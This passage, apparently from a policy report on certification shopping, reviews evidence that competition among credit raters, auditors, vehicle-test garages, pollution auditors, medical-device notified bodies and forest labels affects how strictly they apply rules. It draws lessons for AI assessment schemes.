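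Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, studied 3,714 companies in 27 developed markets between 1994 and 2016. When S&P's share of a region rose by one standard deviation, its ratings later fell by about 0.6 of a notch in the United States and 1.3 notches elsewhere. Their best evidence on cause comes from Japan. In 2007, the American securities regulator officially recognised a Japanese agency, JCR, after a change in the law unrelated to how Moody's and S&P rated Japanese companies. Moody's and S&P lost market share there, and their ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to those of other companies in the region.

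This supports the idea that agencies with less competition are stricter, but stricter ratings are not necessarily better. According to a later summary by Hung, agencies with larger market shares also gave more false warnings of default. Similarly, an assessor that failed every hiring tool would catch all the biased ones, but its verdicts would be useless to employers.

### Mortgage-era securities and the pressure to match a rival

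The evidence of leniency is stronger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were central to the 2008 financial crisis. To create a CDO, a bank pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on the income in slices called tranches. Holders of the safest tranche are paid first. The bank wants as much of the pool as possible to qualify for the top rating, AAA, because investors accept a lower return on AAA-rated debt.

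Issuers of CDOs could shop for ratings more easily than companies selling ordinary bonds. Agencies needed private information about a CDO's pool of assets to rate it, so an issuer could prevent a rating by withholding that information. Until the law changed after the crisis, a bank could also pay a small fee to end an agency's contract and keep the agency's opinion private.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to separate the two causes of inflated ratings described earlier: shopping among honest agencies, and leniency to win business, which they call catering. If agencies were honest, a tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than a tranche rated AAA by only one, since it had passed two checks. Among 2,790 CDOs, the tranches with two AAA ratings did worse. Investors had accepted lower returns on them, apparently because they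 trusted the second opinion.

For 716 of the CDOs, Griffin and colleagues could compare the assumptions each agency had put into its model. The two agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by 30 per cent on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57 per cent. These gaps were large enough to change the size of the AAA tranche by about a tenth. Yet the published ratings hardly ever differed. Of the tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96 per cent by value received AAA from both.

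Adjustments outside the models helped close the gap between Moody's and S&P. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10 per cent larger than S&P's did, S&P typically raised its own figure by 7 per cent. When S&P's assumptions about the underlying debts were more generous, Moody's moved about 3.5 per cent towards S&P. The bankers were well placed to encourage this, because they dealt with both agencies and could tell one what the other would accept. Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that after he refused one questionable deal, the banker got two AAA ratings by bringing in another agency.

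Griffin and colleagues found that larger adjustments predicted later downgrades, whereas the adjusted tranches should have held up well if the adjustments had a good reason, such as information that the model left out. They caution that their estimates only approximate how the agencies influenced each other, and that catering and shopping are hard to separate completely, since an agency has little reason to cater unless its client can go elsewhere.

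In the earlier model of stringency, this would lower *a*, how fully assessors apply the rules, without changing *r*, the written rules. Larkfield's assessor could do the same by keeping a demanding written test but deciding that the accent results fell within an acceptable margin.

### When a new agency made the others stricter

Ratings of governments show that the effect can depend on which agency is the new competitor. Vu and colleagues studied 132 countries between 2000 and 2016 and measured competition by each agency's share of the ratings in a region. They compared the growth of Fitch with that of DBRS, a smaller agency that rated only Canada's government until 2005.

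| Agency whose regional share rose by one standard deviation | Moody's ratings a year later | S&P's ratings a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Fitch | 1.6 notches higher | About 1 notch higher |
| DBRS | 0.5 notch lower | 0.3 notch lower |

DBRS was itself lenient, rating the same countries up to a third of a notch higher than the other agencies. At one point, it was the only one of the four to rate Portugal investment grade, which kept the country's bonds eligible for the European Central Bank's lending and bond-buying programmes. Vu and colleagues suggest that the larger agencies saw Fitch as a serious competitor and matched it, but responded to DBRS by protecting their reputations and letting it look lax. The other three agencies had already rated every country that DBRS rated, so hidden ratings cannot explain the difference.

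The estimates come from six regions over 17 years, which gives only about a hundred combinations of region and year in which to observe competition. The size of the effects is probably less reliable than their direction. Both effects weakened after regulators in the United States and Europe tightened their supervision of rating agencies in 2010.

DBRS's effect varied by market. According to Vu and colleagues, Flynn and Ghent found that DBRS and the larger agencies all loosened their standards as they competed to rate securities backed by commercial mortgages. In Canada, where DBRS was the established agency, it responded to S&P's growth by giving companies more favourable and less informative ratings.

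In other cases competition seems to have improved ratings. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market that had one established agency, A.M. Best. Egan-Jones, which was paid by investors when it began covering American companies, also seems to have improved S&P's ratings. An agency paid by investors wins customers by being accurate, so competing with it gives rivals little reason to be more lenient.

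### Private ratings for insurers

Investors don't always want strict ratings. American insurers can hold less capital against investments with better ratings, so an insurer that buys a private loan may welcome a generous rating as much as the borrower does. Many such loans have private ratings, which the rating agency shows only to the parties involved and to regulators.

Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates America's state insurance regulators, compared private ratings of 109 investments with their own assessments and found that the private ratings were nearly three notches higher on average. The sample was small and not random, and the association later withdrew the published analysis, so the figure may be unreliable. It also can't show whether issuers chose the most generous agency or agencies became more generous to win the work. Still, outsiders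 can't criticise ratings they never see, so a lenient agency avoids one of the risks it would normally face.

### Opinion shopping in company audits

A company's auditor gives an opinion on whether its accounts are fair. The auditor may also warn that the company might not survive the next year, which can frighten lenders and customers. Opinion shopping means choosing an auditor, or threatening to replace one, to get a more favourable opinion.

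Early studies checked whether companies that changed auditors got better opinions afterwards, and found little improvement. But companies that change auditors are often in worse trouble than those that don't. An unfavourable opinion from the new auditor therefore doesn't prove that the change failed to help, because the old auditor might have been even more likely to give one.

In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), the accounting researcher Clive Lennox tested whether British companies kept or changed auditors to avoid unfavourable opinions. Lennox first estimated how a company's finances, its previous opinion and a change of auditor affected its chance of an unfavourable opinion. Lennox then used these estimates to predict that chance for each company if it kept its auditor and if it changed, and checked whether companies tended to make the choice with the lower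 predicted chance.

The figures below are invented.

| Company | Chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor | Chance if it changes | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in serious trouble | 60% | 45% | Changes |
| B, fairly healthy | 20% | 35% | Keeps |

Each company made the better choice for itself. Their average chance of an unfavourable opinion is 32.5 per cent, and it would have been 47.5 per cent if both had done the opposite. Comparing A, which changed auditors and has a 45 per cent chance, with B, which stayed and has a 20 per cent chance, would wrongly suggest that changing auditors is a bad idea. A company can also shop by keeping its current auditor, as B did.

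Lennox found that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors, which suggests that opinion shopping worked. The method is limited because its predictions rely on published information, while a company and its auditor know much more. Successful shopping also does not prove that the final opinion was wrong, since some companies may have left an auditor who was too cautious.

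American auditors of larger listed companies also give an opinion on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) found signs that companies shopped successfully for clean opinions on these controls, and more so where audit firms competed harder. This is fairly direct evidence that competition makes shopping easier, although cities with many audit firms may differ from others in ways the study didn't capture.

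### What public inspection changed

American audit firms used to review each other's work, and a firm could choose its own reviewer. After Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The board sets auditing standards, inspects a selection of audits and can punish firms. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but an audit firm can't choose a different inspector. The board's money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies and broker-dealers, so it doesn't lose income by criticising an audit firm.

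Phillip Lamoreaux tested the effect of inspection in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Many foreign companies list their shares in the United States and use auditors from their own countries. Some governments let American inspectors examine these auditors, and others refused. Where inspectors had access, auditors became more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and clients' profits showed fewer signs of manipulation. The comparison is useful because all the auditors worked under the same American rules, but only some had to expect an inspection. However, countries that admitted the inspectors may also have been improving their own supervision at the time, so inspections may not explain the whole difference.

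The new system drove out some weak auditors as well. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for listed companies. These firms were of lower quality on average, and their former clients seem to have received better audits from their successors. But the inspections and other new rules probably caused both the exits and any improvement in audits, so this isn't clean evidence that competition had lowered audit quality.

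Investors seem to have noticed an improvement in the accounts. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began, a sign that investors trusted the figures more. However, *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies didn't appear to use the board's inspection reports when choosing an auditor. Part of each report stays confidential unless the audit firm fails to fix the problems within a year. Inspections may therefore work mainly by making auditors careful, and much less by helping clients or investors tell good firms from bad ones.

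### The audit regulator in late 2026

Most of this evidence comes from the board's first 15 years, and the board has changed since then. In early 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, removed four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects.

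The board also has less money. Its 2026 budget was cut by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million (Ho 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). In November, the board approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC agrees, the budget will have fallen by about an eighth in two years.

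Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' own internal assessments to decide which clients and parts of the accounts need the most attention. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reported that this could allow the board to inspect more audits. Relying on these assessments would also make the board more dependent on the firms it supervises, since inspectors may miss a risky client that the firm itself overlooked. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported that the board has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement for the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls.

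Audit inspection results have improved recently. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reported better results for the six largest firms in August, and PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* noted that preliminary results for 2024 and 2025 showed fewer deficiencies. The statement used the improvement to argue for a smaller budget. But a lower deficiency rate can mean that auditors are doing better work, that inspectors are choosing easier cases, or that they are judging the same work less harshly. Telling these apart would require giving old and new inspection teams the same audit files, or checking whether companies with clean inspections later corrected their accounts less often.

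## What happens when a firm picks and pays its own inspector?

Researchers can rarely repeat a company audit to check whether the auditor was lenient, but they can repeat a pollution measurement and compare how often similar cars pass the same test at different garages. In these settings, the government sets one written standard, so *r* in the earlier model is fixed. Once researchers have allowed for differences in the cars or factories, any remaining gap between assessors must come from *a*, how fully they apply the rules.

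### Emissions tests in New York

New York State leaves its vehicle emissions tests to licensed private businesses, mostly repair garages. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract customers with cheaper tests, but they can attract them by passing more cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Servicing and repairs on one model of Jeep cost about $2,200 a year, and garages usually keep about half of such income as gross profit. The gross profit from a loyal owner could therefore equal 40 to 100 test fees a year.

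The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other test stations between 2007 and 2010. For each station, Bennett and colleagues counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. Each extra rival raised a car's chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points, after they allowed for its make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so one more rival turned about one failure in 80 into a pass.

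Stations with many rivals might simply see cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that leniency would explain and cleaner cars would not.

| Group | Change in the chance of passing for each extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All stations and cars | +0.089 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.254 |
| Cars from model year 2001 onwards | About zero |
| Stations open for more than a year | +0.073 |
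| Stations in their first year | +0.293 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.107 |
| Luxury cars | No significant change |

The split by model year is the most useful of these comparisons. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets several "readiness indicators", which recover only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from 1996–2000 can pass with at most two indicators unset, and newer cars with at most one, so erasing the codes works better on older cars. Extra rivals raised the pass rate only for the older cars. If competitive neighbourhoods simply had better-maintained cars, the newer ones should have passed more often too. The comparison is imperfect because older cars fail more often, which gives a lenient mechanic more chances to pass a car that should fail.

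Luxury-car owners were less likely than others to switch stations when they had alternatives nearby, so stations had less reason to please them. New stations had few regular customers and often closed within two years, which may explain why they reacted most strongly to rivals.

Another comparison used 442 stations that test only their owners' fleets, such as police cars or a telephone company's vans. These stations have no customers to lose, so nearby rivals shouldn't make them more lenient, and they didn't. But the published coefficients imply that fleet stations' pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each nearby rival, which competition can't explain. Fleet vehicles may get more wear in areas with more stations. If the same is true of private cars, the main estimate understates the effect of competition.

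Competition probably accounts for only a small part of the leniency in vehicle testing. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of an older tailpipe test in California, Mexico and New York that estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. Even a garage with no rival nearby has a reason to be lenient, because it wants its customers to come back for repairs.

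### Roadworthiness tests in Sweden

Sweden tried to remove that motive. Its inspection stations may not repair cars or sell parts or petrol, and they can set their own prices. A state-controlled company had a monopoly until July 2010, when the government let private firms in. The number of stations grew from about 190 to 422 by August 2015.

*Essays on competition and consumer choice* (Habte, 2018) includes a paper, written with the economist Håkan Holm, that analyses 22.5 million inspections from this period. On average, 71 per cent of cars passed. For a station with the median three rivals, a fourth raised the pass rate by 0.43 percentage points, turning about one failure in 70 into a pass. This is close to the New York figure, although the Swedish study counted rivals over much larger areas. A station's market had a radius of 17 kilometres in central Stockholm and 82 kilometres in one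 remote northern municipality.

Habte and Holm accounted for differences between cars by tracking each station over time. If a station in a wealthy suburb always inspects newer cars, that cannot distort a comparison of the same station before and after a rival opens. They also adjusted for national changes from year to year. Without that adjustment, the estimate would have been almost a third larger. Finally, they used each municipality's population to predict the number of rivals, in case new stations had opened where pass rates were already rising. The estimate barely changed, at 0.42 points.

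Their data had less detail on the cars than the New York data. If a new station attracted the owners of the oldest cars, the pass rate at existing stations would rise without any change in how they inspected. A growing town might also attract people with newer cars, which would undermine the use of population. The American study has detailed data on each car but mostly compares different places. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

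The Swedish result also shows that banning side businesses doesn't completely remove the pressure. A failed car needs a second inspection, so drivers have a reason to prefer a station that passes more cars, even if it sells them nothing else.

Neither study inspected the cars again, so a higher pass rate could mean that stations with rivals make fewer unjustified rejections, which would be an improvement. Ruling that out would require testing the same cars twice.

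### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers studied this arrangement in Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and send the results to the state regulator.

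The scheme had many of the usual safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

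Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, a factory could no longer choose its auditor. The researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings. Typically ten days after the original reading, they measured the same pollutants at the same spot without warning the factory. Auditors knew re-checks might happen but not where.

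In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers scored each auditor by how closely its readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise re-checks at factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73 per cent were just within it, at three-quarters of the limit or more. The re-checks found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. Auditors seem to have invented figures that looked compliant without looking too good.

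Across all pollutants, the published estimates imply the following shares of readings over the limit.

| | Over the limit in re-checks | Over the limit in auditors' reports | Auditors' share as a fraction of the re-checks' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid its auditor | 44.3% | 15.5% | 0.35 |
| New rules | 38.5% | 33.1% | 0.86 |

If every violation that auditors reported was real, the last column is a direct estimate of *a*. On that assumption, auditors reported about a third of real violations when the factory chose and paid them, and most of them under the new rules. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent but did not disappear. For airborne particles, auditors under the new rules still put 39 per cent of readings just within the limit, while the re-checks found 14 per cent there.

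The new rules changed what audit firms reported without any need to find more honest auditors. Nine firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules. Its staff and training were the same in both cases, so a regulator that certified auditors on their qualifications alone would have missed the difference.

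### Did the factories pollute less?

Factories under the new rules polluted less, in addition to receiving more truthful reports. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules. Almost all of the improvement was in wastewater, where pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was much smaller and could have been chance.

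The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, more than 70 per cent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's power. For factories less than 50 per cent over the limit, under 10 per cent were. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on filters, even if its audit was accurate.

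The estimated average fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because these factories had long records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

### Which part of the package worked?

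The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. With fewer than 500 factories, the researchers could not expect clear results from testing each change separately. They do have some weaker evidence on individual changes.

The evidence is strongest for the bonuses. Reported pollution had been falling gradually at factories under the new rules, but it rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group when the bonuses began. Auditors apparently became more truthful, since nothing suggests that the factories suddenly became dirtier. But the researchers also selected a new set of auditors at the start of the year in which the bonuses began, so the bonuses may not explain the whole increase.

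There is tentative evidence that the re-checks helped. When auditors had recently faced a surprise re-check at a factory under the old rules, their reports on factories under those rules became more accurate, presumably because they realised they could be re-checked again.

Higher pay probably did little by itself. An auditor who didn't fear a re-check could keep the extra money or return some of it to the factory. Audit firms working under both sets of rules could also have used the extra income for any of their audits, but they reported more honestly only where the new rules applied. Higher pay may have helped when combined with re-checks, because auditors had more to lose.

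Random assignment and payment from a central fund address certification shopping most directly, but the Gujarat experiment did not measure the effect of either one separately, so the case for them rests on reasoning. Re-checks give auditors less reason to be honest if factories can still choose them for their leniency, and random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. A scheme that copied only the random assignment could not count on getting Gujarat's results.

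Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and that the benefit from lower pollution was about $7,300. They call the numbers "far from definitive", partly because the costs include equipment to reduce pollution but not the cost of running it. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time factories or auditors might have found ways to influence the colleges that did the re-checks.

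### What makes factory auditors report more violations?

Clothing brands and other multinationals hire auditors to check whether their suppliers follow rules on safety, working hours and child labour. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

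*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing company at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the audit team included someone who had audited the factory before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

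Money can't easily explain all of this. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look where they found problems last time and may become friendly with the managers. A new team looks at the factory afresh. Even if a buyer pays for the audit, it could therefore still miss many problems by sending the same auditor every year.

These results are less conclusive than Gujarat's because nobody repeated the audits. Buyers may choose to pay when they already suspect a factory, and those audits would then find more violations even if all auditors were equally strict. Still, accounts from the industry fit the finding on payment. Auditors told Human Rights Watch they had been pressured to delete findings, or to keep serious ones out of the report by passing them on orally or in separate emails. Human Rights Watch also cites an analysis of a supplier to 70 global brands. Almost half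 the time, the brand made the supplier cover the cost of the audit itself.

### A fictitious hip implant

In Europe, governments first left medical device manufacturers a wide choice of assessor and then narrowed it. The assessors are notified bodies, the type of organisation that the AI Act now uses for some biometric systems. In 2012 there were more than 70, mostly private. According to the BMJ, the British medical journal, a certificate from any one of them let a manufacturer sell its device all over Europe, and doctors and patients could not see the scientific evidence behind it.

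In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as representatives of a Chinese company with a new metal hip. They had based its design on an implant that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They took it to 14 notified bodies in five countries (Medical Xpress, *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation*, 2012). One meeting was in an office block in Seoul (Cohen, *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, 2012).

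The hip won provisional approval in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. A representative of one body told the reporters that the body was on the side of manufacturers, not patients, and its fee depended partly on whether the device passed. Some bodies also seemed keen to help with sales. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports an allegation that an executive in Budapest explained how to present the Chinese implant as a European product.

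A provisional approval isn't a certificate, and a full review might have found the problem. The test also doesn't show that most notified bodies were lenient, but a manufacturer needed only one lenient body.

### The PIP breast implants

By then, Europe already had a scandal involving a real device. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after some 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. The BMJ (2012) listed the company's implant among devices that Europe had approved and the American regulator had rejected.

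The PIP case, often cited alongside the fake hip, shows a different weakness. PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, reviewed the design and audited the company's quality system. It announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. A strict assessor that followed the same procedure could also have missed the fraud, so the case can be explained without assuming that PIP chose a lenient one.

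In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old law to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that something might be wrong. To catch the problem at PIP, someone needed to open an implant or compare the company's silicone purchases with its sales. In the model's terms, much of the PIP failure was therefore in *r*, the written rules, and making auditors more independent would not have fixed it.

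### Stricter supervision and its costs

The Commission proposed a new medical-device law in September 2012, a month before the reporters published their findings. In its comment *New scandal over medical devices*, the European public-health group EPHA argued that the fake hip made stricter rules urgent. From 2013, before the full law passed, national authorities had to assess notified bodies jointly with experts from the Commission and other member states, so a lax authority could no longer approve one alone. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years.

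The new law, adopted in 2017, went further and made every notified body apply for designation again. When it took effect in May 2021, about 20 had qualified, compared with almost 80 at the time of the fake hip. The reforms removed fewer lenient bodies than this fall suggests, because some bodies had merged or decided the work no longer paid, British ones had lost their status when the United Kingdom left the EU, and others were still waiting for a decision.

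Manufacturers now had fewer assessors to choose from and needed new certificates, often backed by more clinical evidence. By October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications under the new law and issued about 2,000 certificates. A typical application took more than a year. Hospitals and manufacturers warned that useful devices would disappear from the market, including some for rare conditions, which sold too few units to justify the expense. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, so patients continued to receive devices approved under the old rules.

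The shortage of notified bodies caused only part of the delay. Many manufacturers also applied late or sent in incomplete files, and a more thorough review takes longer however many assessors there are. The EU made the delay worse by raising the requirements for assessors and for devices at almost the same time.

The shortage probably reduced certification shopping in one respect. A notified body with a year's queue loses little when a client leaves, so it can more easily refuse a certificate. It also has less reason to work quickly or keep its fees down, and a small manufacturer may struggle to find any body willing to take it on. It is harder to establish whether the implants became safer, because a faulty hip implant can take years to fail and the devices certified under the new law are still fairly new.

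## Did rival forest, coffee and clothing labels weaken each other's rules?

In forestry, coffee and clothing, private groups wrote the rules, whereas the garages in New York and the auditors in Gujarat applied rules written by a government. A company in these markets could often choose between a label created by campaigners and one created by its own industry. All three markets have had rival labels or codes since the 1990s, so they are the closest precedent for AI schemes with different owners and standards.

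### Two labels for the world's forests

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a binding convention to protect forests. *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007) traces forest certification to that failure, which led many environmental groups to work through markets instead. In 1993, WWF, other campaign groups and a few businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). It sets rules for managing forests, and wood from forests that pass an audit can carry its label.

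Many timber companies objected that the FSC was rigid, expensive and unsuited to small producers. *Explaining variation in the multiplicity of private social and environmental regulation* (Turcotte, Reinecke and den Hond, 2013) describes how the industry responded with its own labels. The American Forest and Paper Association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994. European forest owners and companies founded PEFC in 1999. It grew into an umbrella for national schemes, and by 2012 it recognised schemes in 30 countries, including SFI.

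An industry label can be weak even without a rival. In 1941, American timber owners launched the Tree Farm System, partly to head off government regulation. At first its rules covered fire prevention but not soil, wildlife or water, and some certified owners broke even those. Within a few years the system tightened its controls and broadened its rules, although no other label was competing with it. Competition is therefore only one possible explanation when a later label becomes weaker or stricter.

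Overdevest argued in 2010 that rivalry with the FSC raised the industry's standards. Turcotte and colleagues retell one of the examples, in which the American retailer Home Depot commissioned an independent comparison in 1999 after hearing a claim that SFI was equivalent to the FSC. The comparison found that the FSC was better, and SFI then revised its programme substantially. Studies in Sweden and Finland reached a similar conclusion about PEFC and put pressure on it to catch up.

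This depended on a buyer large enough to matter to timber companies and willing to pay for a comparison. Campaigners had helped create such buyers by pressing retailers, including B&Q and IKEA, to favour certified wood. The order of events fits Overdevest's argument but doesn't prove it, because campaigners were also criticising the timber industry directly. It also can't test the prediction in Fischer and Lyon's model that an industry label becomes less strict when a campaign group's label appears, because SFI never existed without the FSC.

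Public buyers had a more mixed influence. The British government's timber policy accepted either FSC or PEFC certificates, so a supplier gained nothing by choosing the stricter one under that policy. LEED, an American rating for green buildings, however, gave credit for FSC wood specifically.

### How to measure whether written rules became stricter

SFI's revision could have made its standard much longer without preventing much logging. McDermott, Cashore and Kanowski (2009) argue in *Setting the Bar* that comparisons of forest policy have focused on broad goals and overlooked the specific requirements that determine what happens in the forest. For example, two labels can both promise to protect streams while only one forbids logging within a fixed distance of the water.

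*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compared the FSC's American standard with SFI's on 48 issues between 2008 and 2016. It measured scope, prescriptiveness and policy settings separately. Scope is whether a standard addresses an issue at all. Prescriptiveness is how little freedom a rule leaves the company. The policy setting is the level the rule requires, such as the maximum size of a clearcut, an area where loggers remove nearly all the trees.

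The invented rules below show how the coding of prescriptiveness works.

| Rule on logging near streams | Coding |
|---|---|
| None | Outside the standard's scope |
| Managers should consider leaving some trees | Flexible, because the company can decline |
| Managers must write a plan to protect streams | Somewhat prescriptive, because it demands a procedure |
| Managers must leave every tree within 15 metres | Most prescriptive, because it demands a result |

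A company could satisfy the third rule with a plan that protects very little. The fourth leaves an auditor much less to argue about.

Both labels revised their standards in 2010. Judge-Lord and colleagues found the following changes in prescriptiveness.

| Change in 2010 | Issues |
|---|---|
| At least one label added requirements and the gap widened | 18 |
| One label added requirements while the other removed some, and the gap widened | 3 |
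| Both added requirements and the gap stayed the same | 3 |
| One label added requirements and the gap narrowed | 1 |
| One label removed requirements and the gap narrowed | 2 |
| No change | 21 |

On 16 issues, almost all of them ecological, only the FSC added requirements, and it was already the more prescriptive label on each. The FSC removed requirements on two issues, benefits for local communities and rights to land, which brought it closer to SFI. There was no issue on which both labels became less prescriptive, as would happen in a race to the bottom.

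In 2015, SFI added requirements on toxic chemicals, plantations and logging on tribal land, where the FSC had been more demanding. These requirements probably cost timber companies money, so they were not just things SFI's members would have done anyway. Over the whole period, though, both labels' written rules in the United States became more prescriptive, and they grew further apart because the FSC's changed faster.

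Overdevest's argument could still be right. The Home Depot comparison predates these measurements by nine years, so SFI may have caught up quickly at first and fallen behind later. The choice of issues also matters, and Judge-Lord and colleagues note that some earlier researchers found convergence after looking at only a few issues. Outside the United States, the pattern looks more like upward convergence. Between 2008 and 2015, PEFC's international rules became more prescriptive at a slightly faster rate than the FSC's, with new requirements on labour and indigenous peoples, though the FSC remained well ahead on ecology.

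### Why more rules can leave a label just as easy to pass

SFI was the more prescriptive label on a few issues, such as training workers, educating the public, using more of each felled tree and managing how logged land looks. Most of these practices help timber companies or improve the industry's image. A training requirement adds no burden for a company that already trains its loggers.

An AI scheme could grow in the same way. Suppose a scheme for hiring software added ten requirements on staff training, record-keeping and public reports. Larkfield's interview scorer would still pass, so *r*, the strictness of the written rules, would not change. A single limit on how much scores can differ between accents could raise *r*.

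Prescriptiveness can be a misleading measure even when a rule concerns real harm. A firm limit of 500 hectares on clearcuts would count as more prescriptive than an instruction to keep clearcuts as small as possible, but it has no effect if nobody in the region clears more than 200 hectares. The policy settings therefore need a separate comparison. Those results are harder to add up because metres of protected riverbank and hours of safety training have no common unit.

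Rules with similar wording can also differ greatly in what they require. On indigenous peoples' rights, SFI asked for a written policy committing the company to recognise and respect them, whereas the FSC required the free, prior and informed consent of the people affected. A buyer who checked only whether each label "covers indigenous rights" would answer yes for both. Judge-Lord and colleagues found that the two labels covered much the same issues throughout, but that SFI often lacked the mandatory thresholds.

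Their study deals only with written rules. It doesn't measure how thoroughly auditors applied them.

### Competing certifiers under the same forest label

The FSC leaves audits to competing certifiers, all of which issue the same label. A shopper who sees the label on a notebook doesn't know which certifier approved the forest, so a lenient certifier has little reputation to lose among shoppers.

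Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, measured how much these certifiers differ, using FSC audit reports for 2015 to 2019 from regions with about a third of all FSC certificates. Certifiers must report major violations, such as a logging plan that the forest could not sustain or missing insurance for workers. The company must correct them to keep its certificate, and five or more in one audit lead to suspension. Certifiers reported at least one major violation in a quarter of the yearly results and five or more in 2 per cent.

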